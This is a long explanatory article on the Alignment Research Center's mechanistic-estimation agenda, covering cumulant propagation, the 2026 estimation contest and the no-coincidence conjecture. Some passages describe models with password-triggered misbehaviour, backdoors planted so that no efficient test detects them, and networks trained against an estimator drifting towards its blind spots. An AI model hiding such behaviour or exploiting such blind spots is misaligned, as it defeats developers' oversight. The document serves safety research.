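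The same approach works for random logical formulas and for the permanents of matrices whose entries are randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Permanents with mixed signs are #P-hard to approximate within any fixed factor in the worst case, but here the estimator only has to match the squared error of sampling on average over random matrices. ARC has no solution yet for half-spaces that a learning algorithm has chosen.

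### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues study networks with $n$ inputs, $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each, and $n$ outputs. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the weights are independent Gaussians with variance $2/n$. The task is to estimate each output's average over all inputs for one particular draw of the weights. Their method, cumulant propagation, carries a statistical summary of the units' values from one layer to the next. Christiano and colleagues introduced it in 2022, but Wu and colleagues added the details that make it competitive with sampling.

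The simplest version tracks means and a single average variance. Each unit adds up many small terms, so its sum $z$ is roughly Gaussian over random inputs. If $z$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average after a ReLU is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of a point. With $\sigma = 1$, this gives about 0.40 for $\mu = 0$ and 0.70 for $\mu = 0.5$. Multiplying these averages by the next layer's weights gives the means of its sums, and the process repeats until the output.

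Units in the same layer read the same inputs, so their sums are correlated. The second version therefore tracks the whole covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A weight matrix $W$ changes it to $W\Sigma W^{\top}$, with no approximation. The activation function is harder to handle. Expanding it in Hermite polynomials turns the covariance of two units' outputs into a power series in the covariance $C$ of their sums. For ReLU and two sums with mean 0 and variance 1, the series begins

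$$\frac{C}{4} + \frac{C^2}{4\pi} + \dots$$

In a random network of width 256, $C$ is typically around $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.06, for two different units. The first term then gives 0.0150, and the true value is 0.0153. But the covariance of a sum with itself is 1, and the first term then gives 0.25 instead of 0.34, so the algorithm computes variances separately, with exact one-dimensional integrals. When Wu and colleagues removed this adjustment and a related one for odd orders, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and the method performed worse than sampling.

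Means and covariances are the first- and second-order cumulants. The third cumulant of three quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. Suppose two values are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a third is their product. All three means and all three covariances are zero, but the third cumulant is 1. For a Gaussian distribution, every cumulant of order three or higher is zero, so these cumulants measure how far a layer's activity is from Gaussian.

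The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order $K$ and ignores most of the rest. High-order cumulants are small in a wide random network, so the mean squared error is of order $1/n^K$. A table of $K$-th-order cumulants has $n^K$ entries, and passing it through a weight matrix takes around $n^{K+1}$ steps. From the third order on, a factorised form of the table saves a factor of $n$.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with this saving, the algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$. The result holds when $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$ and shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. Sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, because every run multiplies by $n \times n$ matrices. Ignoring constant factors, the algorithm is therefore a thousand times faster at a width of 1,000. The proof treats the depth as fixed,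 averages the error over random weights, and assumes that the activation function is a polynomial. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

### Tests on small networks

The main experiments used ReLU networks of width 256. Wu and colleagues ran each network on $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) inputs to get reference values. With four hidden layers, the best versions of their algorithm beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in places by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of around 1,000. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on plain sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

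The advantage disappears in deeper networks. At eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows like $(L/n)^K$, which roughly fits their measurements. If so, doubling the depth multiplies the third-order version's error by eight, while sampling's error stays the same.

All these comparisons count arithmetic operations. On actual hardware, the algorithms are often slower than sampling, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (multilayer perceptrons, or plain layered networks). ARC has not seriously tried to optimise the code.

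### A rare-event test

To study rare outputs, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU layer with a test of whether each unit's sum exceeds 3, so the average output is the probability of passing. They gave the third-order algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. That many runs can't reliably detect a probability much below 1 in 5,695, or $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$.

For probabilities 100 times smaller than that, the algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the true value. It beat every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller, at around $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Below that, no method did much better than answering zero.

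The second-best method used samples to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant of each final sum, then extrapolated to the threshold. The third-best used only the mean and variance and assumed a Gaussian tail. Answering zero came fourth, and plain sampling came last. At a probability of $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, most sets of 5,695 runs contain no hits, but a single hit gives an estimate about 100 times too high.

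The third cumulant matters much more in the tail than near the middle of the distribution. For a sum scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with third cumulant $\kappa$, the standard first correction to the Gaussian probability of exceeding $t$ is

$$\frac{\kappa}{6}\,(t^2 - 1)\,\varphi(t).$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$, the probability of exceeding the mean changes from 50% to 49.3%, while the probability of exceeding it by at least 4.5 standard deviations rises from $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$ to $8.5 \times 10^{-6}$. With $\kappa = -0.1$, the corrected probability at 4.5 standard deviations is negative, so a short expansion can fail far from the mean.

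The test also uses an easy kind of rare event, a sum crossing a threshold. We can learn something about the sum's extreme values from its typical ones. A network that misbehaves only when given a password doesn't approach that behaviour gradually, so its ordinary outputs don't provide similar information.

### The 2026 contest

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited others to improve on its algorithm. Entrants to its contest, run with the company AIcrowd, wrote programs that predicted a random ReLU network's average final activations from its weights, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. Any method was allowed, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

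In the first full round of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks in that round were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that ran the same fixed, carefully spaced set of inputs through every network. It reports a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference, on a scale that rewards both low computation and low error. The entry counts as "mechanistic" by ARC's rule of thumb because it uses no random inputs, but it still estimates each network's average outputs from its behaviour on a set of test inputs.

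The organisers made the second-round networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, explicitly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduced the ratio of depth to width from $1/8$ to $1/64$, which is also the ratio in the four-layer networks Wu and colleagues tested. Under their conjectured scaling, the change cuts the third-order error by a factor of 512.

Cumulant methods did much better on these networks. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, a contestant ranked about tenth in September, reported that a third-order method beat sampling by a factor of about 200. The original third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the allowed computation, so much of the work went into reducing that computation. Claude wrote all of the code under the contestant's direction. The entry isn't purely deductive either, because it includes a table of 16 constants fitted to eight sample networks.

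These scores are provisional, because AIcrowd bases the prizes on a rerun with unseen networks. They fit the pattern in ARC's experiments, in which cumulant methods outperform sampling on wide, shallow networks and sampling catches up as depth grows. ARC may still be right that the best possible algorithm for deep networks is mechanistic, but the first round didn't produce such an algorithm.

### Why the hardness results still stand

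These results don't make #P-hard problems easy, because the theorem of Wu and colleagues bounds an average over random weights, and networks that encode difficult formulas hardly affect that average. A clause unit of the kind described earlier depends on only three inputs, so its other weights are close to zero. In a random network of width 256, the chance that a given unit's other 253 weights are all within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero is about $10^{-278}$, and an encoded formula needs many such units. Other hard networks may look different, but the theorem allows the algorithm to fail on any sufficiently rare set of networks, provided the errors aren't enormous.

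The theorem also doesn't guarantee a small multiplicative error. Its tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks no faster than a power of $1/n$, which is too coarse to distinguish a probability of zero from one of $2^{-n}$. Sampling gives additive guarantees of this kind for every network, without contradicting any hardness result. The rare-event test measured relative error, but averaged it over groups of random networks with similar probabilities, so it gives no guarantee for any single network.

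Unlike the theorem, the matching sampling principle applies to every setting of the weights. The hardness results do not rule it out, because the estimator only has to be as accurate as sampling and can use advice that may be infeasible to find.

### Where the method should break

If the depth grows in proportion to the width, $L/n$ stays constant, and the conjectured error no longer shrinks as the network gets larger. Matching sampling in this case is an open problem. Matching it at very high precision on a network of fixed width is also open, because the approximations rely on large width to make high-order cumulants small. On narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

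Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every step, so the activity already depends on the matrix that multiplies it next. In a layered random network, each weight matrix is independent of the activity it receives, which is why the new sums are nearly Gaussian. Recurrent networks can also carry out any computation, and ARC thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance in them than in layered ones. It suspects that solving the random recurrent case would be major progress towards the full principle.

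The algorithm isn't built for trained weights, which are the most important case. Training can make one high-order cumulant large while leaving the lower ones small. For example, if a unit learned the parity of ten input bits, the unit and the bits would have a large eleventh-order joint cumulant, but all their lower-order joint cumulants could be zero. A third-order method would then treat the unit as unrelated to its inputs.

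Wu and colleagues first encountered this problem when they used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the estimates may get worse once the weights are no longer random. Another possible cause is that sampling errors partly cancel over many training steps, while a mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction each time.

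ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts training with random weights. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice after each training step to identify which high-order cumulants have become important. ARC expects this step to be much harder.

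## Networks selected by training: explanations that exist and explanations that can be found

Training adjusts a random network until it behaves as its developers want, so an estimate that is right on average for random networks may be badly wrong for a trained one. The Alignment Research Center explores this with a model that misbehaves exactly when its input satisfies a logical formula $F$. How well we can estimate the probability of misbehaviour depends on where $F$ came from.

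### A formula drawn at random

Multiplying the clause probabilities gives $(7/8)^k$, the average found earlier for random formulas with $k$ clauses. For the three-clause formula, this estimate is $(7/8)^3 \approx 0.67$, but the true value is $0.625$. The estimate is too high because no two of these clauses can fail on the same input. Independent failures would sometimes overlap, leaving more inputs that satisfy the formula.

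ARC describes two refinements. One takes into account how many variables are true. If most entries in a formula are unnegated, an input with many true variables tends to satisfy all the clauses together, so independence gives too low an estimate. The refined method considers inputs with exactly $m$ of the $n$ variables true, multiplies the clause probabilities for those inputs, and then averages over $m$:

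$$\sum_{m=0}^{n} \frac{\binom{n}{m}}{2^n} \prod_{j=1}^{k} \big(1 - q_j(m)\big).$$

Here $q_j(m)$ is the chance that clause $j$ fails when $m$ randomly chosen variables are true. ARC's worked example mistakenly uses the chance that all three entries of a clause are true, although one true entry is enough to satisfy the clause. For 100 clauses without negations over 100 variables, the refinement raises the estimate from $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$. The three-clause formula has five unnegated entries and four negated ones, so its estimate stays at $0.67$.

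The other refinement handles each variable separately. Suppose $x_1$ appears in 20 clauses and is never negated. If $x_1$ is true, all 20 clauses hold. If it is false, each clause has two entries left, and all 20 hold with probability $(3/4)^{20}$, or 0.3%. The average of the two cases is about $0.50$, so this one unbalanced variable raises the estimate about sevenfold from the simple product, $(7/8)^{20} \approx 0.07$.

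ARC combines the estimates for different variables by linear regression, using formulas with random signs as the reference class. For that class, the regression adds up the changes due to each variable. In the three-clause formula, $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ each appear once with each sign, and each lowers the estimate by about $0.014$. The result is $0.615$, much closer to $0.625$.

However, the sum doesn't have to be a valid probability. In a formula with 34 clauses and 51 variables, where each variable appears once negated and once unnegated, every variable lowers the estimate by $1/49$ of its original value, so the 51 reductions make the total negative. ARC acknowledges this and notes that the obvious fixes give up other desirable properties.

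### A formula chosen on purpose

These estimates can be badly wrong if someone selected $F$. Suppose a programmer picks a secret assignment of 100 variables and draws random clauses, keeping only those the assignment satisfies, until there are 1,000. Multiplying the clause probabilities gives an estimate of $(7/8)^{1000} \approx 10^{-58}$ for the probability that a random assignment satisfies the formula. But the secret assignment satisfies it, so the true probability is at least $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. The estimate is too low by a factor of at least $7 \times 10^{27}$.

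We can correct the estimate without finding the secret assignment if we know how the programmer chose the clauses. Formulas produced by this procedure have about four satisfying assignments on average, so a sensible estimate is $4/2^{100}$.

ARC hopes to do something similar for trained networks. Training selected the network, so all the information about that selection was available to a process that used no more compute than training. ARC wants to start from an estimate that treats the network as random and gradually add the information that training used. ARC hopes this information would be enough to reveal a model that would sometimes deliberately cause a catastrophe.

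### What layer-by-layer estimates miss

An estimator also needs a way to represent information about a network. Many estimators model the network's activity one layer at a time. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which the estimator calculates how the next layer transforms the current distribution of activity, then replaces the result with the closest distribution of some manageable kind, such as a Gaussian.

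The replacement loses information about how the network computed each value, so such an estimator gives $0.5$ for the earlier network that compares $h(x)$ with itself and always outputs 1. More generally, the estimator assumes that its errors in different layers are unrelated, and this assumption fails when the layers do similar calculations.

A better estimator would treat $h(x)$ as one coin flip shared by both layers, but this requires a model of all the layers together. ARC points out that such a model may give some probability to combinations of activations that no input can produce. If the network contains checks that its activations are consistent, every real input passes them, but the model predicts some failures.

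Allowing only combinations that some input produces avoids this error. The model then corresponds to a distribution $Q$ over inputs, and its estimate is exactly the output probability under $Q$. But this rules out some sensible estimates, such as $1/(2N)$ for ARC's hard-to-distinguish functions, half of which are zero everywhere and half of which are 1 at exactly one of $N$ points. If a function is zero everywhere, every $Q$ gives exactly 0, so an estimate above 0 would show that the function is 1 somewhere. An efficient estimator can't generally determine this, so it has to return 0, which has twice the expected squared error of $1/(2N)$.

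ARC suggests keeping only summaries, such as means and correlations, instead of a complete distribution. No single distribution has to match all of these summaries, as long as nobody can point to a specific contradiction between them. Cumulant propagation, the method ARC uses for wide random networks, already keeps summaries of this kind. Wu notes that when the method tracks more than means and covariances, it no longer corresponds to choosing the closest distribution from a simpler family.

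An estimator can also learn the wrong features of a network. If it learns the features that best describe typical activity, it may miss one that matters only in rare cases. ARC's example is a "lethality" feature, which might be very useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe but almost useless for describing ordinary inputs. ARC calls it a major open question how to find a training objective that rewards learning such features.

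### Explanations that nobody can find

Advice could correct many of these errors by pointing out the structure that an estimator misses. The no-coincidence principle implies that suitable advice exists, but someone also has to find it. Wu's most optimistic possibility is that an efficient algorithm can explain every coincidence, but he calls this "way too good to be true". A weaker possibility is that whenever an efficient process produces coincidences, another efficient process can explain them. This would be enough for trained networks, because training is an efficient process.

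Cryptography makes even the weaker possibility doubtful. A technique called indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program without changing its behaviour, so that, roughly speaking, efficient inspection of the new code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour. More precisely, if two programs of the same size give the same outputs on all inputs, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a rewritten program came from. Most cryptographers believe that this is possible for all programs.

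Suppose someone builds a reversible circuit that has no hits because it treats inputs ending in $n$ zeros as a special case. A verifier might recognise the special case in the original circuit, but obfuscation would hide it. Without advice, the verifier would have to recognise the circuit from its behaviour. Wu considers this conceivable but "a much bigger ask".

A short explanation still exists, because a record of how the author built and rewrote the circuit can serve as advice, as with the disguised circuits described earlier. Such circuits are therefore compatible with the computational no-coincidence conjecture, even though nobody could find the explanation from the finished circuit alone. A trained network could also have a short explanation that nobody could find from its weights alone. Wu cites a proof that, in certain settings, someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor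 in it that no efficient test detects.

Wu's remaining hope rests on two advantages that AI developers have over someone who sees only the finished code. They have a complete record of training, and the explanation only has to cover what the model itself uses. If training never meaningfully changed some part of a network, the model probably has no plan that depends on exactly how that part behaves, so a rough estimate based on random weights may be good enough. Wu also suspects that a single training step can't create a complete backdoor, because each step favors only immediate improvement.

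### Building the explanation during training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to build the explanation alongside the network during training. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives an early argument that this might be computationally feasible. If an explanation has no more parameters than the network, a random search for it should take no longer than a random search for the network. The argument extends to training in small steps if each small change to the network requires only an equally small change to the explanation.

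An explanation can be larger than the system it explains. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules, which take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Explaining some regularity on the grid might require describing a pattern of 250 cells. ARC's example is gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. They affect a large simulation only because they often form by chance, so a search through random cells will find them using no more computation than the simulation. ARC therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model, but admitted that it had no strong argument for this.

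The Alignment Research Center later made the idea precise in a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. For every training algorithm $T$, there should be an explaining algorithm $E$ that takes at most a constant factor longer. Both receive the same random seed $s$, which determines the initial weights and the random choice of data at each step. $T$ produces the weights $T(s)$, and $E$ produces the advice $E(s)$. A mechanistic estimator $G$ must then match sampling on average over training runs and contexts:

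$$\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\Big[\big(G(T(s),E(s),c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_{c,s}\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big].$$

Because $E$ has the seed, it can follow every step of training. If $T$ built a backdoor and then obfuscated the network, $E$ could observe the backdoor before the obfuscation. If $E$ takes as long as $T$, the total running time doubles. ARC calls this an "alignment tax of 100%" and considers it a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe. But $E$ could also take a thousand times as long as $T$, which is still a constant factor, and no developer could afford that for a large model.

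The statement also requires accuracy only on average, so the advice may be bad for a small share of training runs. And although it requires a suitable $E$ to exist for each $T$, it includes no method for writing one. If an attacker hides structure in the training data or starting weights, an $E$ that contains the attacker's secret might explain the resulting network, but the developers wouldn't know the secret.

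By late 2025, ARC had made progress on a simple trained case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which gradient descent trains only the second layer of weights. Training can make high-order cumulants large, so ARC approximated the network's final sum by a polynomial in the inputs instead of propagating cumulants, and put the polynomial's coefficients in the advice. ARC believed that $E$ could learn these coefficients during training. The estimator must then sum an infinite series that depends on them. ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input, but had no complete method for more moderate widths.

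For deeper networks, Wu and colleagues suggest splitting partly trained weights into a structured component, which training selected to improve performance, and a random component. They leave the details to future work.

### Whether anyone must be able to check the advice

"Train and explain" doesn't require $G$ to check that the advice is true, because ARC thinks some true facts about a network have no short, checkable explanation. Suppose $T$ draws a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. If each network's output depends on ten input bits and is otherwise unstructured, its average is the share of ones among 1,024 coin flips. Most of these averages are within a few percentage points of $0.5$, but the highest of a million is typically about $0.58$.

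No structure in the chosen network explains the excess. $E$ has followed the selection, so it can include in its advice that $T$ picked a network with an unusually high average. If $G$ has time for only 100 runs, it can't confirm this and has to rely on the advice.

ARC considers a stricter version in which $G$ must be able to check the advice but may take longer by a factor equal to the size of the network's description. For a network with a billion weights, that factor is at least a billion. ARC doesn't expect this to be feasible. It argues that checking is unnecessary because the guarantee already covers whatever advice $E$ produces.

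This argument works for developers who run $E$ themselves. A regulator who receives a network and its advice from a developer has no such guarantee, and might have to repeat the training run to get one. The conjecture about reversible circuits is stricter, because its verifier must reject 99% of random circuits whatever advice it receives.

### What the advice might contain

The Alignment Research Center uses AlphaZero, a powerful game-playing network that had no training set, to illustrate its idea of advice as compression. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm can reproduce the network's weights from a random seed. But running this program repeats all of training, so the advice might also need to include a longer program that runs faster, then an even longer and faster one, and so on.

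In an earlier proposal from ARC, the advice is a single program that is much shorter than the network's description and quickly rebuilds the network. The estimator would check that the program works, then analyse the program instead of the network, using a method that is accurate for anything that can't be compressed further. The proposal assumes, without proof, that any structure capable of misleading the estimator makes the network compressible, and that $E$ can find the compressed version about as quickly as $T$ finds the network.

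ARC has little evidence for either assumption. In ARC's 2026 overview, a researcher speaking for himself admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example, and warns that continued failure to find good simple ones would be "a huge red flag".

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the search for explanations can focus on the right things. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory connecting the two. An algorithm that rewards deep explanations might use up its compute rediscovering gravity before it reaches anything relevant to deception. But if the algorithm is allowed to accept facts without explaining them, it might also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked" as a fact.

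In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi's essay, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that its plan had changed. ARC now wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that helps with typical questions about it. The estimator would handle unstructured details by computing for longer, so the explanation wouldn't have to cover them. ARC would accept unexplained facts only about the outside world, such as "Obama" often following "Barack" in text, and would try to explain everything the network computes. The new plan makes it clearer what needs explaining, but it doesn't provide an algorithm for finding the explanation.

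In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says it is "very likely" that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. His main reason for optimism is that mathematicians have reliably explained the phenomena they found by hand, and he hopes that gradient descent can similarly explain what gradient descent finds. Obfuscated programs show that explaining can be much harder than finding for someone who sees only the finished code, which is why ARC's plan depends on watching the network while it trains.

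## What follows for safety estimates if the conjecture is false

Following a network through training helps only if an explanation of the network exists. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is the most precise version of that assumption, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls its belief in the conjecture "at least partly load-bearing" for its agenda. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and move to another line of research. None of ARC's estimation algorithms assumes the conjecture, so they would work as well as before, but there would be less reason to expect similar algorithms for trained networks.

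### From circuits to estimates

A network can simulate a reversible circuit, and a circuit can simulate a network whose numbers have finitely many digits, but this doesn't prove that the conjecture holds for networks exactly when it holds for circuits. A verifier only has to reject 99% of random instances, and a network that simulates a circuit has a layout that is very unlikely in a random network. A verifier for networks could accept every network with that layout without examining the simulated circuit, so it could succeed even if every verifier for circuits fails. Likewise, a verifier for circuits could accept every circuit with the layout of a simulated network.

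Trained networks make up a negligible fraction of all networks, so a verifier could accept every one of them, safe or unsafe, and still reject 99% of random networks. The Alignment Research Center concedes that its formal version of the conjecture is weaker than what it hopes for, because the advice that makes a verifier accept doesn't have to describe any structure in the circuit.

A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post urged ARC to show that the abstract conjecture implies the concrete result ARC wants. The commenter also sketched a version for transformers, in which the surprising property is a low average error at predicting text from some source. A trivial verifier satisfies this version without revealing anything about how the transformer makes its predictions. If the average error is low, the error is low on at least one text, and that text can serve as the advice. The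 verifier runs the transformer on it and accepts if the error is low. With the usual random starting weights, a transformer spreads its predictions over tens of thousands of tokens and does badly on every text, so no advice works.

The conjecture also concerns an event that never happens, while a safety estimate has to quantify a small probability. A verifier that recognises circuits in which the event never happens may not help distinguish a probability of $10^{-9}$ from one of $10^{-12}$.

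A refutation would not directly contradict the matching sampling principle either. Under the principle, the estimator must return exactly 0 for a circuit without hits, because the circuit's output never varies and so the allowed error is zero. But the estimator doesn't have to check its advice, so the advice can be that there are no hits. The conjecture and the principle rest on the same intuition about structure, but neither is known to imply the other.

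### Ways the conjecture could be false

The conjecture could be false only because of how it is worded. The version for neural networks already has this problem, since about 37% of random networks would by chance have the property it describes. A failure of this kind is not evidence about whether explanations exist, and correcting the statement would fix it.

The conjecture could also be false because of rare, strange circuits. It is false if every fast verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits fails to accept some circuit with $P$. A verifier can contain a finite list of exceptions, so the missed circuits must include arbitrarily large ones. But there might be only one of each size, and training might never produce anything like them.

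Inexplicable circuits would be hard to exhibit. If someone described a family of circuits and proved that none of them has a hit, the proof could serve as advice for every circuit in the family. A commenter concluded that nobody could ever prove a counterexample. The Alignment Research Center replied that a proof might show that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying that circuit. Engineers could therefore learn that the conjecture is false without having an inexplicable circuit to study.

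The most worrying possibility is that inexplicable circuits are common. They can't be common among random circuits, because almost none of those have $P$, but they could make up a large share of the circuits with $P$, or appear in many trained networks. Dunbar and Aaronson write that a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits "can be common", and that we should then expect them inside AI models. This claim is much stronger than what a refutation formally implies, since the conjecture could be false with only one inexplicable circuit of each size.

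That inference has another gap. As explained earlier, a verifier can accept any circuit that a fast program prints from a description somewhat shorter than the circuit. The same rule, applied to networks, covers any network whose training code, data and random seed together take fewer bits than its weights, provided training is fast enough. AlphaZero is the obvious candidate. Such a network could not refute the network version of the conjecture, however hard its weights are to interpret. But the "explanation" is only that a certain training run produced the network, which doesn't show whether it is safe. The rule may not cover language models, because their training text can be longer than their weights.

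The table shows what each case would mean for safety, assuming that networks resemble circuits in this respect. Here, "a guarantee for every network" means that every network that surprisingly never produces some output has advice that a verifier accepts.

| Case | Guarantee for every network | Guarantee for most trained networks | Estimate without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| False through a flaw in the wording | No change | No change | No change |
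| False because of a few strange circuits | Lost | Possible, given an argument that training avoids them | Little change |
| False, with inexplicable circuits common in trained networks | Lost | Lost, unless developers change the architecture or the training | Still possible, but some large errors would have no explanation |
| True | Advice exists, perhaps out of reach | Still needs a way to find useful advice | More reason to look for structure, but no bound on the error |

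*Heuristic explanations*, a short outside summary of ARC's agenda, lists the worst case as the agenda's target. A few strange circuits would therefore matter more to ARC than to a developer who only wants a good chance of success on an ordinary training run.

### If the conjecture is true

A proof that some verifier exists need not identify it, and a known verifier would still need advice. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, an essay by a former ARC intern, gives the example of a circuit that always outputs 0 because the Riemann hypothesis is true. A complete explanation of this circuit must include a proof of the hypothesis, and nobody had one until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the computer-checked proof described earlier. The advice can now contain the shortened Lean version, which is about 76,000 lines long. Because that length is fixed, the proof is short compared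 with a large enough circuit.

Acceptance by a verifier would also be weak evidence that a network never gives a certain output. Suppose one random network in a million has this property, and the verifier accepts 1% of random networks when given the best advice. Then only about one accepted network in 10,000 has the property. De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* gives a method for lowering the 1%, but the method depends on the doubtful assumption discussed earlier. Even a far lower rate would apply only to random networks, and the verifier could still accept every trained network.

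A correct explanation might not be useful. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post asked whether saying that a network stores a compressed copy of its training data and interpolates would count as an explanation. Such an explanation could account for most of the network's accuracy without ruling out dangerous interactions between the stored pieces. ARC replied that its explanations would contain many learned regularities, and that it had not fully worked out what they would look like.

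In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete, even though he is confident that explanations exist. He sees a significant chance that, if the approach fails, ARC will find out within six to twelve months. Other safeguards are therefore worth having whether or not the conjecture is true.

### What would survive a refutation

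Sampling doesn't require an explanation of the network's behavior. Its guarantee holds for every network, but only for the input distribution the tester uses. If a system will answer $Q$ queries, showing with 95% confidence that the expected number of failures is below one takes about $3Q$ test runs with no failures. For a system that answers a billion queries a day for a year, that is about 1.1 trillion runs, or three years' worth of use.

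The guarantees for average-case estimators such as cumulant propagation would also still hold, since the theorem behind them doesn't depend on the conjecture. But selection weakens these guarantees. Suppose an estimator fails badly on a fraction $\delta$ of random networks, and training amounts to picking the best of $K$ random draws. Then the chance that the chosen network is one of the failures is at most $K\delta$. With $\delta = 10^{-9}$ and a million draws, this chance is at most one in a thousand. With a billion draws, the bound reaches 1 and is uninformative, and gradient descent finds networks that random search would need far more than a billion draws to find.

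Verification methods give bounds that are certain but often loose. Interval propagation, for example, calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs, as if all the inputs could take their worst values at once. For a random ReLU network of width 256, with weights of variance $2/256$ and inputs between $-1$ and $1$, it puts each weighted sum in the fourth layer between roughly $-13{,}000$ and $13{,}000$. A bound based on how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector limits these sums to about 500 in absolute value, and a typical sum on random $\pm 1$ inputs is around $1.4$. The second bound therefore proves that the sums stay below 1,000, but interval propagation can't.

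Developers could also build systems that are easy to analyse. Suppose every action has to pass a small filter that receives only a 30-bit summary of it. Developers could run the filter on all $2^{30}$ (about a billion) possible summaries and find exactly which ones it accepts. But the filter can't respond to anything the summary leaves out, and each extra bit doubles the number of summaries to check. Restricting the whole network, for example to a program that reads its input once and uses little memory, would also make exact calculation possible, but it would reduce the system's abilities much more than adding a filter would.

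### Whether worst-case hardness matters in practice

A few inexplicable circuits might matter little, just as the NP-hardness of SAT doesn't prevent solvers from succeeding on many large formulas. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* takes roughly this view. It argues that any sufficiently ambitious version of the no-coincidence principle will almost certainly fail because of cryptography or Gödel's theorems. But it also argues that people get far with logic anyway and that many NP-hard tasks are manageable on realistic problems. The essay suggests assuming that a reason exists and asking what tools someone with enormous computing power would use to find it.

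The comparison with SAT solvers is encouraging only if trained networks resemble the formulas that solvers handle well. Many of those formulas describe chips and programs that people designed to work in an orderly way. By contrast, the Alignment Research Center warns that gradient descent has optimised a model's weights to look good to us, "and quite possibly to fool us". Including a hard problem also takes little computation. Checking that two 1,024-bit numbers multiply to a given product takes about a million AND gates and a similar number of adders, while finding the two factors may be infeasible.

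An estimator's rare errors can become common among networks selected for passing it. Suppose an estimator never raises a false alarm and misses 1% of dangerous networks. If 1% of candidate networks are dangerous, about one in 10,000 of those that pass is dangerous, but if 99% of candidates are dangerous, about half of those that pass are. The last step of ARC's plan is to train the model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, which could push it towards the networks the estimator gets wrong. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate under this training, and good results on ordinary networks don't show that an estimator will.

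### Which inputs the estimate covers

ARC's plan begins with an input distribution $D$ that a search process adjusts to make catastrophe as likely as possible. The formal statement of the matching sampling principle instead uses uniformly random bits as inputs. Critics object that an estimate for an input distribution fixed in advance can miss behaviour that depends on a difference between testing and use.

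The Alignment Research Center's partial answer is that a generative model can turn random bits into realistic inputs, and that we can treat this model as part of the network. This makes the formal statement more general than it looks, but someone still has to choose the generator. An estimate carries over to a different distribution $D'$ only if no input becomes much more likely. If $D'(x) \le K \cdot D(x)$ for every $x$, then

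$$\Pr_{x \sim D'}[\text{failure}] \le K \cdot \Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{failure}].$$

For long texts, $K$ can be very large. If $D'$ makes each token of a 1,000-token text 1% more likely than $D$ does, the whole text is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, times as likely. If each token is 10% more likely, the factor is about $10^{41}$.

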